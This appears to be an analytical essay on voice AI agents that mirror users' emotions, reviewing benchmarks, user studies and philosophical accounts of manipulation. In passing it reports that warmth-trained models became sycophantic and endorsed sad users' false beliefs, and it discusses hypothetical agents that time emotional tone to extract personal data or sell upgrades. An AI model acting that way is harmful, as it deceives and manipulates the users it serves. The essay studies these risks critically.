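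Today's commercial products offer less precise controls. Google has a setting called Affective Dialog for some of its live voice models. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, a model with this setting on is meant to interpret the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions and respond accordingly. This is the clearest documented case of a company offering emotional adaptation as a feature. It isn't necessarily mirroring, though, because an agent that answers anger calmly is also responding to the user's tone.

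A model could also learn to mirror by imitating people. People start to sound a little more alike when they talk to each other, so a model trained to predict what comes next in recordings of conversations could learn to do the same, even if no one intended it. No company seems to have shown that its product mirrors emotion for this reason.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports another kind of copying. In rare cases during testing, OpenAI's model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue audio can do so in either speaker's voice, and sometimes continues in the user's instead of its own.

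OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices made with voice actors and adding a classifier that checks whether the output still sounds like the chosen voice. If it doesn't, the system ends the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. But it checks the speaker's apparent identity, so it would presumably let through a preset voice that grew angry along with an angry caller. The incident shows that a speech model can copy something about its user without being asked to, but it isn't evidence of emotional mirroring.

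Training on ratings could have a similar effect. Developers often score several of a model's replies, then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the people giving the scores prefer replies that match their mood, the model will learn to match it, even if its instructions don't mention mirroring. Experiments on users could test whether people do prefer such replies. No company appears to have documented a commercial voice model learning to mirror users this way either.

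How a trained voice model responds to emotion depends on what the scoring rewards. In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic scorer for this kind of training that grades spoken replies from 1 to 4 for emotional intelligence. A correct but emotionally detached reply gets a 2, while a reply can get a 4 by, for instance, guiding the user's emotions constructively. In heated conversations, the guidelines call for empathy first and then de-escalation. A voice model trained on these grades should therefore learn to calm angry users.

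Wang and colleagues tested how often various models give a reply the correct grade:

| Grader | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations from YouTube |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 86.0% | not reported |
| EmoS | 83.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 52.6% | 36.0% |
| Random guessing | 26.4% | not reported |

These figures measure how well a model judges replies, not how closely its own voice matches a user's. The two general-purpose models are also no longer current. EmoS had an advantage on the synthetic conversations because it was trained on similar ones, with replies and grades both written by another language model. On real speech it gave the wrong grade more than a third of the time, and a voice model trained on its scores would also be trained on those errors.

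### How closely current agents match

*SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured emotional matching directly. It used 5,419 excerpts from recorded conversations in which one person asks a question and the other answers. Seven voice models received the audio up to the end of the question and produced their own spoken answers. Software estimated the arousal and valence of each question and answer, and the researchers calculated how strongly the estimates for the answers correlated with those for the questions.

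| Who answered | Arousal correlation | Valence correlation | Pitch variation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.321 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.299 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-native-audio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.161 |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.219 |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.164 |
| Mini-Omni | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.176 |

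Most of the models came fairly close to people on valence but not on arousal. The question's arousal explains 28% of the variation in arousal among people's answers (the correlation of 0.53, squared), compared with 6% for Gemini-3.1-flash-live and less than 0.5% for GPT-realtime-2. With thousands of excerpts, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

A model could produce this pattern by responding to words and largely ignoring the voice. A transcript often shows whether someone is pleased or upset, but it gives less information about how loudly or excitedly they are speaking. The software that estimates valence may also respond to words, which would make the answers look better matched in tone than they are.

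Closer matching didn't go with more natural-sounding emotion. Thebaud and colleagues also used a model trained to judge whether the emotions in an exchange seem natural. Gemini-3.1-flash-live, the best at matching arousal, scored 10.16, second from last among the seven models. GPT-realtime-2, which barely matched arousal, scored 10.89, close to the 11.10 for people. These scores are automatic, so we can't infer from them which answers listeners would prefer.

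### Why a correlation is not a slope

It would be wrong to read the figure of 0.25 as meaning that Gemini moves a quarter as far as the user does. That would be a matching slope of 0.25, whereas a correlation measures only how consistently two things move together. The two are related by

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{answer}}}{s_{\text{question}}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and each $s$ is the standard deviation of arousal, among the answers or among the questions. An agent that always moves exactly a tenth as far as the user has a perfect correlation of 1 but a slope of only 0.1. An agent with a correlation of 0.25 has a slope of 0.5 if its arousal varies twice as much as its users' does, and about 0.13 if it varies half as much.

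Thebaud and colleagues report the correlations but not these standard deviations, so we can't calculate the slopes. GPT-realtime-2's pitch varied about half as much as people's, while Gemini-3.1-flash-live's varied nearly as much. If arousal follows the same pattern, the gap between the two models is even wider in slope than in correlation. But the pitch figures describe variation within an answer, and an agent whose pitch varies a lot could still sound equally lively with everyone.

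A correlation near zero is also ambiguous. Suppose half of an agent's callers are delighted and half are angry. If the agent gets livelier with delighted callers and calmer with angry ones to the same degree, the two effects cancel and the overall correlation can be zero. An agent that ignores arousal would get the same result. Calculating the slope separately for each emotion would distinguish the two agents. Sympatheia, for instance, would probably look less responsive on this benchmark than it is.

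The benchmark also uses only one answer per excerpt, so its correlation compares different speakers and mixes people who are always loud with people who have just become upset. An agent could be livelier with lively people and still not react when a calm caller loses her temper. Entrainment can also build up over a conversation, and one answer is too short to show it.

The figure for people may be inflated as well. The speakers had been talking to their partners before the question came up, in conversations of up to ten minutes, and some were improvising scenes meant to bring out particular emotions. Two people acting out a quarrel will both sound agitated because of the scene, even if neither voice influences the other. The models heard the earlier conversation but joined it only for one reply. So 0.53 is a useful comparison, but it doesn't measure how much one person's voice changes another's.

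### Newer voice models

Nobody seems to have published the same correlations for the voice models released since. The newest results cover parts of the problem, including loudness, which is the simplest thing to match. In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) played five whispered requests, including one for a reminder while a baby was asleep, to each of seven systems, among them OpenAI's newer GPT-Live and gpt-realtime-2.1. Only two of the 35 requests got a noticeably quieter reply, defined as less than 0.7 times the system's usual level (a drop of about 3 decibels).

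Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave one of the two quiet replies, and a pipeline gave the other. The pipeline's language model worked from a transcript, so it can't have been reacting to the whispering. GPT-Live answered nine of the ten whispered or shouted requests suitably but never lowered its voice. Five whispers per system is a tiny sample, but the results show no sign that these agents spontaneously match a user's volume.

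Voice agents can fail to match mild emotion partly because they don't detect it. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, asked eight audio-input models the same questions in a neutral voice and a mildly frustrated one. When the wording was neutral, each model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. When the wording was frustrated, they did so in 40% to 75% of clips. Seven of the eight recognised strongly acted anger at least 73% of the time, so they can detect emotion in a voice when it is obvious enough.

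People also had difficulty recognising the mild frustration. They labelled 56% of the frustrated clips and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. In the two models whose internal workings they could examine, Luo and colleagues found traces of the frustrated voice that faded before the model answered. An agent with this limitation would miss growing irritation in a caller who remains polite, so it couldn't deliberately match that emotion.

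A voice agent may recognize a caller's strong emotion, and even mention it, without acting on it. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four live voice systems as emergency dispatchers calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. Three of the four could reliably identify the distress when asked directly. But all four ended the call in every one of five runs, as they did when the caller was calm. When told to pay attention to how the caller sounded, they mentioned the distress more often but, with one exception, still hung up.

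Newer versions haven't clearly improved on this. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether a speaker's voice changes a model's decisions in cases where it should. The score fell by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15) from the live version of Gemini 2.5 to that of Gemini 3.8.

Following instructions about tone is a different skill, and developers report progress on it. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports a score of 4.00 out of 5 for switching between emotions, up from 2.93. It also gives empathy scores, but these need some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading. In Luo and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled only 1.1% of the mildly frustrated voices as frustrated, so it may be grading empathy largely by the words.

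He and colleagues found the same difference between what an agent can do and what it does unprompted. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live whispered in eight of ten cases when a user asked it to, but lowered its voice for only one of the five users who whispered to it. Its voice can therefore match users more closely than it does, and a company might get some of that closer matching just by changing the instructions.

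## What do emotion-matching voice agents do to their users?

Several teams have had people talk to agents that adapt to their emotion or way of speaking. Nearly all the teams changed the agent's words along with its tone, or changed only its words, so kinder words might account for most of the benefit, as they seemed to for the virtual-reality counsellor described earlier.

### Sympathy when the agent gets it wrong

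The largest of these experiments closely resembles the missing-rent example. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues asked 394 people to play customers contacting a bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. The assistant used Hume AI's voice interface, which estimates users' emotions from their voices and adapts its speech. One of the four authors works for Hume.

Participants got either an empathic or a non-empathic assistant. The empathic one responded to emotional signals in the caller's voice with supportive, validating language and adjusted its tone. The other was polite and professional but never acknowledged how the caller felt. For half the participants, the assistant also repeatedly misunderstood them at set points before solving the problem.

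When nothing went wrong, the two versions did about equally well. After failures, users of the empathic version were more satisfied (4.34 on average, against 3.36) and reported less verbal aggression (3.79 against 4.22). Both versions had instructions to misunderstand callers in the same way, so the empathic one presumably raised satisfaction without providing better service.

This is good evidence that an empathic agent can soften the effect of its own mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of matched tone, because the wording changed too. The agent may not have been mirroring callers. Efthymiou and colleagues don't report whether its voice became more or less like an angry caller's, and supportive language is closer to a complementary response than to shared anger. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the empathic version, because an agent that keeps misunderstanding you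 and never acknowledges your annoyance probably seems colder than one that acknowledges it once and apologises.

Efthymiou and colleagues also tracked anger in callers' voices during the failures. Anger rose by 0.00077 points per message with the non-empathic agent (p = .004) and showed no significant trend with the empathic one. The two trends seem to differ (p ≈ .01, calculated from the reported standard errors), but the rise is tiny, about 0.015 points over 20 messages on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. Hume's software also produced the anger scores, so scores from another company's software or from human listeners would be more convincing.

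The proposed explanation is that people attributed more of a mind to the empathic agent, so it felt more like a social presence, and this raised their satisfaction. This route accounts for 0.21 points of satisfaction, much less than the 0.98-point gap after failures. Participants also answered all these questions after the call, so being pleased with the outcome might have led them to attribute more of a mind to the agent.

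### Sympathetic words in an unchanged voice

*Reading the Mood Behind Words* tests more cleanly whether people benefit when an agent takes their tone into account. Thirty students each spoke 12 scripted sentences to two versions of its virtual-reality agent, acting happy, sad or angry as instructed. Nine of the sentences were emotionally neutral, so only the voice conveyed the emotion. One version of the agent received the emotion label described earlier, and the other received only the transcript.

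The students felt more rapport with the version that received the label (p < .001). The difference was about 0.73 standard deviations of the change in each person's rating, so it isn't directly comparable with a *d* between two separate groups. They also found it more engaging and more humanlike, and 28 of the 30 said they would rather use it in future. Some called the other version a "stiff and cynical chatbot", although it scored higher on attractiveness and interest.

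The versions differed only in wording, so people liked an agent whose *words* suited their tone. That conclusion is tentative because the version with the label also expressed more sympathy overall. The recogniser mislabelled most angry speech, so the agent must often have responded to the wrong emotion, and people still liked it.

A control condition could settle this by giving the agent emotion labels from another student's session, much as the avatar experiments replayed another person's head movements. That agent would express just as much sympathy, but at the wrong moments. If people liked it nearly as much as the original, an agent would hardly need to detect emotion to build rapport.

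The students also tried both versions in a single session, with the same sentences, so they could easily have worked out what the researchers were testing. Anyone told to sound sad would know what the agent was supposed to detect.

### Copying how someone talks

An older experiment did alter the agent's voice. Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, built an agent that followed changes in the user's pitch, loudness and speaking rate. It worked in four steps:

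1. It tracked the user's average pitch and loudness as a baseline.
2. It compared the user's last five utterances with that baseline.
3. It raised or lowered its own pitch and loudness to match any change, and adjusted its speaking rate.
4. It chose, from its ten most likely replies, those closest to the user's sentence length, repetition and use of pronouns.

The third step is close to the matching slope defined earlier because the agent responded to how far users moved from their normal voice. A naturally loud person would therefore not make the agent permanently loud.

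Thirty people talked to the agent for 18 minutes on average about everyday subjects such as films, a party and a trip to London. The agent matched the style of only half of them. Matching made no detectable difference to how much people enjoyed the interaction (p = .84) or trusted the agent (p = .22). The trust result corresponds to a *d* of about 0.46 in favour of matching. With 15 people per group, only a *d* of at least 0.75 would have been significant, so the experiment can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

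Hoegen and colleagues emphasise that people with a "high consideration" style, who pause more and speak more moderately, trusted the matching agent more (4.56 against 3.6, p = .027). Faster, louder "high involvement" speakers trusted the two agents about equally. But the high consideration comparison involves groups of only nine and five people, and the difference between the two types of speaker wasn't significant (p = .079), so the result is little more than a reasonable idea to test again.

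They also cite two earlier results in favour of matching. Levitan and colleagues found that people rated an avatar as more reliable and likable when its prosody adapted to theirs. Shamekhi and colleagues found that people preferred whichever agent shared their conversational style. Neither result concerns emotion specifically.

When a conversation goes badly, an agent that matches a user's speaking style can end up matching their emotion too, since frustrated people often speak louder and faster. Hoegen and colleagues warn of a "negative spiral" in which an agent annoys a user, copies the resulting frustration and annoys the user further. They didn't test for such spirals, but they cite a study of text chat in which people who were more similar in their use of negative words tended to trust each other less. An agent that copied an angry bank customer's loudness without checking why it had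 changed could easily make the customer angrier.

### A voice that changed what people chose

Much larger effects come from an experiment in which the voice did not adapt to the listener. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether the style of a synthetic female voice could steer 36 Mandarin speakers on a simulated shopping site and in a question-answering task. They compared authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain voices with a neutral voice like that of a commercial assistant.

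The abstract reports "behavioral manipulation" of up to 2,027.6%. This is the *relative* rise in how often people chose the option that the researchers were promoting:

$$\frac{61.7 - 2.9}{2.9} \times 100 \approx 2{,}027.6\%$$

In other words, 2.9% of choices went to the promoted option with the neutral voice and 61.7% with the authoritative one. The percentage is enormous mainly because the starting figure was tiny, as a comparison with the question-answering task shows:

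| Task | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,027.6% |
| Question-answering | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 240.5% |

The voice had almost the same absolute effect in both tasks, but the relative rise was more than eight times as large for shopping. The shopping figure is also very sensitive to individual choices. If each participant made one such choice, 2.9% would be a single person, and a second person choosing that option would have cut the relative rise to roughly 960%.

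A rise of over 50 percentage points would still be remarkable, but part of it may come from making one option stand out. Zhang and colleagues applied the special voice to the statements they wanted to promote, and a loud chime before the promoted product might have worked too. Participants were clicking on a mock website and not spending their own money. They were all young (22.6 years old on average) and recruited through acquaintances.

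Emotional and friendly voices were often most effective at moderate intensity, and an exaggerated urgent voice could provoke resistance. In a preliminary test, 24 listeners could tell normal from exaggerated versions only 55.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

According to Communications of the ACM, Leiva, Dubiel and Sergeeva at the University of Luxembourg also concluded from their tests that synthetic voice cues directly affect users' choices. This shows that tone can influence behaviour without matching the user's emotion. A company that wanted to sell more might do better with one persuasive voice for everybody than with a voice that follows each caller's mood.

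### What happens when people know it's an AI

Callers may respond differently to an emotional voice if they know a machine is producing it. Fan and Liu tested this in *When Machines Speak with Feeling* by varying only what they told listeners about the speakers. They played 53 people short Mandarin messages in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. Some messages were human recordings and others were synthetic, but 26 participants were told that every speaker was human and 27 that every speaker was an AI.

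People who thought the speaker was human trusted it 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale. They also felt more empathy, said they were more likely to donate, and scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on willingness to follow its advice. The true source of the clips can't explain these differences because both groups heard a mixture.

The label affected trust most when the voice was angry (*d* = 1.37) and less when it was sad (0.73) or happy (0.57). An AI that answered anger with anger might therefore lose more trust than a person who did the same. This is speculative because the speakers in this experiment weren't replying to an angry listener, and a colleague angrily criticising your project differs from a machine that shares your anger at the bank.

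Emotional tone had no significant effect on whether people would follow advice. This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, because tone varied with the situation (a donation request, for example, came in a neutral or an angry voice, while personal advice came in a sad or a happy one) and each person heard only a few messages. Fan and Liu also never matched the voice to the listener's mood, so we can't tell from their results whether an AI label weakens the effect of mirroring in particular.

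The label can also have the opposite effect. Hoegen and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Gratch and colleagues with SimSensei, a virtual interviewer for healthcare. Participants disclosed more when they believed an AI was interviewing them than when they believed a person was operating the character. A plausible explanation is that people worry less about being judged by a machine. Someone might ignore an AI's request for a donation but tell it about a drinking problem they had hidden from their doctor.

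### The gap on compliance and disclosure

No study of voice agents appears to have randomly varied the emotional match and then recorded what users bought, agreed to or revealed, an experiment also missing from the research on human voices. The banking study comes nearest to a realistic service call, but the agent's task was only to help callers, not to get anything from them. The shopping study measured choices but involved no matching, and the virtual-reality study measured rapport but didn't ask participants to do a favour or reveal a secret.

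The indirect evidence on disclosure is also about fixed tones. Fan and Liu cite cross-cultural research by Baharin and colleagues in which an interested-sounding voice made people more willing to disclose personal information. An agent can use the same interested tone with every user, so this effect doesn't require mirroring. The research on angry and happy voices also showed that willingness to disclose is only weakly related to what people then disclose.

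The third step in the chain from tone to influence has some support, since people seem to like agents that respond to their emotions, at least when the response includes suitable words. There is almost no evidence for the fourth step, that people then do more of what the agent asks, and the research on human mimics gives little reason to expect a large effect.

### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

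All of these experiments lasted minutes, whereas people may talk to a companion app for months. The longest relevant experiment is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT and randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

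The trial measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

The March version and the accompanying summaries reported differences between the conditions. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reported that voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing than text after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. OpenAI also reported that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. It linked personal conversations to greater loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to lower dependence.

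The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, is more cautious. Its abstract reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it tended to show more dependence and problematic use.

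The revised account is more reliable, partly because controlling for usage can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose an engaging voice makes people talk for twice as long, and the extra time makes them lonelier. If researchers compare only people who talked for equally long, that harm disappears from the results. The comparison can also show a harm that doesn't exist, because light users of an engaging voice may differ from light users of text.

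With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.22 between two modes on any one outcome. Large average effects are therefore unlikely, at least over four weeks and with the voices available at the time. Smaller effects, or larger ones in a vulnerable minority, remain possible.

The link with heavy use is harder to interpret because the trial did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. Lonely people may use it more, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both. The link with trust has the same problem. The trial varied neither mirroring nor trust, so it can't show that mirroring builds trust or that trust builds dependence. Even a clear difference between the engaging and neutral voices would not have isolated the effect of mirroring, because the voices differed in overall style.

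Phang and colleagues also compared how people used text and voice outside the trial. They ran automatic classifiers on nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 to look for emotional signs such as users seeking support or the model using pet names. Most signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But people chose between text and voice themselves, so those who wanted emotional support may have preferred voice.

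A comparison of OpenAI's two voice modes at the time suggests that hearing the user's tone was not the main reason. One was a pipeline and the other a speech-to-speech model with access to tone, and conversations with the pipeline were slightly more likely to contain emotional signs. Phang and colleagues suggest that this was because the speech-to-speech mode was still new to users, which may fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison gives no sign that access to tone drew people into more emotional conversations.

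### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Training an agent to be warm may also make it more likely to tell users things that are false. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies and then tested them on questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The errors included false factual claims, support for conspiracy theories and bad medical advice.

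The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. The people who most want comfort would therefore get the least reliable answers.

The experiment used written messages and trained models to be warm with everyone, not to match each user's emotion. A voice agent could mirror a caller's tone and still give correct information, and a calm, complementary agent could be warm enough to have the same problem. But a developer who rewards a voice model for sounding caring may change what it says as well as how it sounds. If the woman with the missing rent says miserably that the bank must have stolen it, an agent trained this way might agree with her instead of telling her that she typed the wrong account number.

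## When is emotion-matching manipulation?

An agent that agrees with a miserable caller's mistake can harm her without manipulating her, and an agent can manipulate someone without doing any harm. Laws define manipulation in their own ways, but philosophers have tried to explain what makes an influence manipulative, and their main accounts disagree about some of the things a voice agent might do. Three cases bring out the differences:

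- A man phones an insurer to report that his wife has died. The agent slows down and softens its voice.
- A woman gets more and more excited while booking a holiday. When the agent asks for her card number, it sounds as excited as she does.
- A man tells a companion app at two in the morning that he has nobody to talk to. In the same low, flat voice, the agent replies that it knows the feeling. Then it asks for his date of birth, his employer and access to his contacts.

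The insurer's agent matches the widower's quietness but expresses sympathy instead of grief, so it comes closer to a complementary response than the other two do.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

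On this account, the insurer's agent doesn't seem to be manipulating the widower. He can hear that it has gone quiet and can guess why, and it isn't steering him towards any decision. The companion app does seem manipulative, because although the man knows that he is handing over his contacts, he probably doesn't know that the company timed the sad voice to come just before the request.

The holiday agent is harder to classify, because it isn't clear what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the influence. The outcome isn't hidden here, since everyone knows what a request for a card number is for, but the mechanism usually is, because people rarely notice when someone copies them. If a hidden mechanism were enough,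 most mirroring that affects a decision would be suspect, even when it was meant kindly.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also argues that people can be manipulated even when they see what is being done to them. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, and she cancels the trip anyway. In Klenk's own example, a marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children gets advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them and still begins to doubt her decision.

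Another objection is that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If the holiday agent uses the same excited voice on two buyers and only one realises what it is doing, then on this account it manipulates only the other, although it treats both the same way. The company could even claim to have solved the problem by teaching its customers to spot the technique. Counting *attempts* to hide an influence as manipulation would avoid this, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject that change.

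### Faulty emotions and misplaced attention

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) says that a manipulator adjusts another person's "psychological levers", which are their beliefs, desires and emotions. Noggle sets ideals for each of these. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person further from these ideals.

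The ideal about attention matters most for mirroring, because it explains how an agent can misuse a reasonable emotion. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is justifiably anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs, which have nothing to do with the decision, so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully.

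The companion app does something similar. The man has good reason to feel lonely, but his loneliness is irrelevant to whether a company should have his contacts. The agent may also lead him to believe, falsely, that it shares his feeling. Noggle lists tone of voice among the ways to create an impression without asserting anything, and a low, sad voice suggests a shared feeling. When the agent says "I know the feeling", it asserts one.

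Softening a voice for the widower passes this test, since it doesn't make his sadness less appropriate or distract him from what he needs to do. The holiday agent may or may not be manipulative. Excitement suits a holiday, and an agent that merely matches the buyer's excitement might not increase it. Matching is manipulative if the company wants her thinking about the beach while she accepts a no-refund clause. Noggle concedes that we have no settled criteria for which emotion a situation calls for, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a cheerful voice at checkout is manipulative.

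Charm is also a problem for Noggle's 1996 account. In his encyclopedia entry, revised in March 2026, he acknowledges that charm offensives, nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve trickery or any faulty mental state. This gap matters for voice AI because the worry is that its tone will make users like it, and that liking it will make them comply, which is essentially a charm offensive.

Noggle tries to close the gap with a newer theory, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. He defended it in a 2025 book and discusses it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). One such mistake is acting against your better judgement. A buyer who had decided against the room upgrade, but pays for it because refusing would spoil the mood, makes this mistake. Someone who gladly does a small favour for a pleasant agent may not be making any mistake, and it is debatable whether the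 agent has manipulated them.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account looks at how the influencer chose the method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

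Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he switches to "indifference" because "careless" made people imagine someone lazy, whereas manipulators often plan meticulously.

If the holiday company tries four voices on random callers and keeps the one that sells the most upgrades, its engineers are indifferent in Klenk's sense, however carefully they work. They would have kept any voice that sold more, whether or not it helped buyers judge if an upgrade was worth the price. The companion app's designers are indifferent in the same way if they chose the sad voice because it got more people to share their contacts.

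Even the insurer might be manipulating the widower by Klenk's definition, depending on why it chose the soft voice. If the voice was meant to help bereaved callers follow what they have to do and why, the insurer isn't indifferent in Klenk's sense. But if the insurer only wanted higher satisfaction scores, the agent is manipulating the widower into feeling satisfied, though it probably does him no harm. Klenk accepts that his definition is broad, and he thinks such manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents influence young children. His account therefore identifies influences that need a justification, and a soft voice for a grieving man is easy to justify.

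Klenk's account also works better for machines that have no intentions. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time spent. It could easily settle on tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. The same would be true of a voice model that learned from sales figures to match a buyer's excitement, even if nobody at the company had thought about mirroring. The 1996 definition would not count this as manipulation, because nobody was *trying* to lead the buyer astray, but Klenk's can, because nothing in the selection process depended on helping her see her reasons. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls this kind of risk "unwitting manipulation". Another option, mentioned in the entry, is to blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it. That seems right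 for a company that could have checked what its agent had learned.

### Is a machine different from a good salesperson?

Critics say four differences make emotion-matching more worrying in an agent than in a salesperson, who also gets excited when a customer does.

Machine mirroring is one-sided. A caller can often hear that a salesperson is bored or doubts the product, but an AI agent's voice doesn't have to reveal anything the company wants hidden. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, an AI that listens patiently and never interrupts. For a while the friend became forgetful and shallow, "but that has since been fixed". Human friends change too, but a company can't alter their personalities overnight.

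A company can also tune the mirroring to a commercial goal. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns that agents with access to a person's vocal inflections could adjust their tactics in real time to be as persuasive as possible. It accepts that copying someone's speech rhythm and intonation could be useful in a tutor or an assistant, but calls for heavy regulation because of the potential for abuse. The warning is a prediction, not a finding. Still, a company can compare tones of voice across millions of calls, while a salesperson learns from a few thousand customers at most.

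Small effects also add up when an AI agent takes millions of calls. Suppose that matching a buyer's excitement raises the share who accept an upgrade from 10% to 10.5%. A salesperson who takes 2,000 calls a year would sell ten extra upgrades, and a company whose agent takes 20 million calls would sell 100,000. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that we should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards on manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people.

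Finally, the agent may be expressing a feeling that doesn't exist. *Feeling Machines* (2025) argues that empathy built on pattern matching can blur the line between companionship and exploitation, particularly when the operator has commercial interests. Whether the feeling is real matters more for a companion app than for an insurer. The widower mainly needs the insurer to deal with his claim, but the lonely man may value the reply because he thinks someone feels as he does.

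One reply is that people already express emotions they don't feel as part of their jobs. Companies train call-centre staff to sound sympathetic, and a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may feel none of the warmth in her voice. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whom the encyclopedia entry cites, goes further and argues that manipulation is a pervasive and often valuable part of human relationships, including romantic ones. A voice agent also has to speak in *some* tone, so it can't avoid influencing people altogether.

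This reply has some merit, but the entry gives a counterexample. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the fact that every voice has some effect doesn't justify choosing the one that best weakens a buyer's judgement. The comparison with salespeople doesn't show that the agent's behaviour is fine either, because some of what salespeople do is manipulative.

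Users may also want an agent that responds to their mood, as 28 of the 30 students in the virtual-reality study did. But those students weren't choosing an agent that uses sympathy to get their contacts, so their preference doesn't show that users want one.

The last reply is that mirroring may not work very well. No study of voice agents has shown that emotional matching makes people buy or disclose more, and the effects of human mimicry on behaviour are uncertain. How much this helps a company depends on how manipulation is defined. For Susser and colleagues, hidden influence must succeed to count as manipulation, so mirroring that has no effect doesn't qualify. For Noggle and Klenk, the attempt is enough. If the effects are weak, there is good reason to worry less about any one caller, but that does little to defend a company that is trying to strengthen them.

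### Panic, rage and elation

Matching can also do harm when nobody is trying to influence anyone. If a caller panics and the agent speeds up to match her, she may take its urgency as confirmation that something is badly wrong. This could start the same kind of negative spiral as when an agent copies a caller's frustration.

The matching slope gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Let *m* be the agent's slope, and let *c* be how far the caller's arousal moves when the agent's moves by one unit. If bad news alone would raise the caller's arousal by one point, the total rise once the two have finished reacting to each other is

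$$\frac{1}{1-mc}$$

With a *c* of 0.3, an agent that matches fully (*m* = 1) turns a one-point rise in the caller's arousal into a rise of 1.43 points. An agent that matches halfway (*m* = 0.5) gives 1.18, and one that becomes half a point calmer for every point the caller's arousal rises (*m* = −0.5) gives 0.87. If *mc* reached 1, the caller's arousal would keep climbing until something else stopped it.

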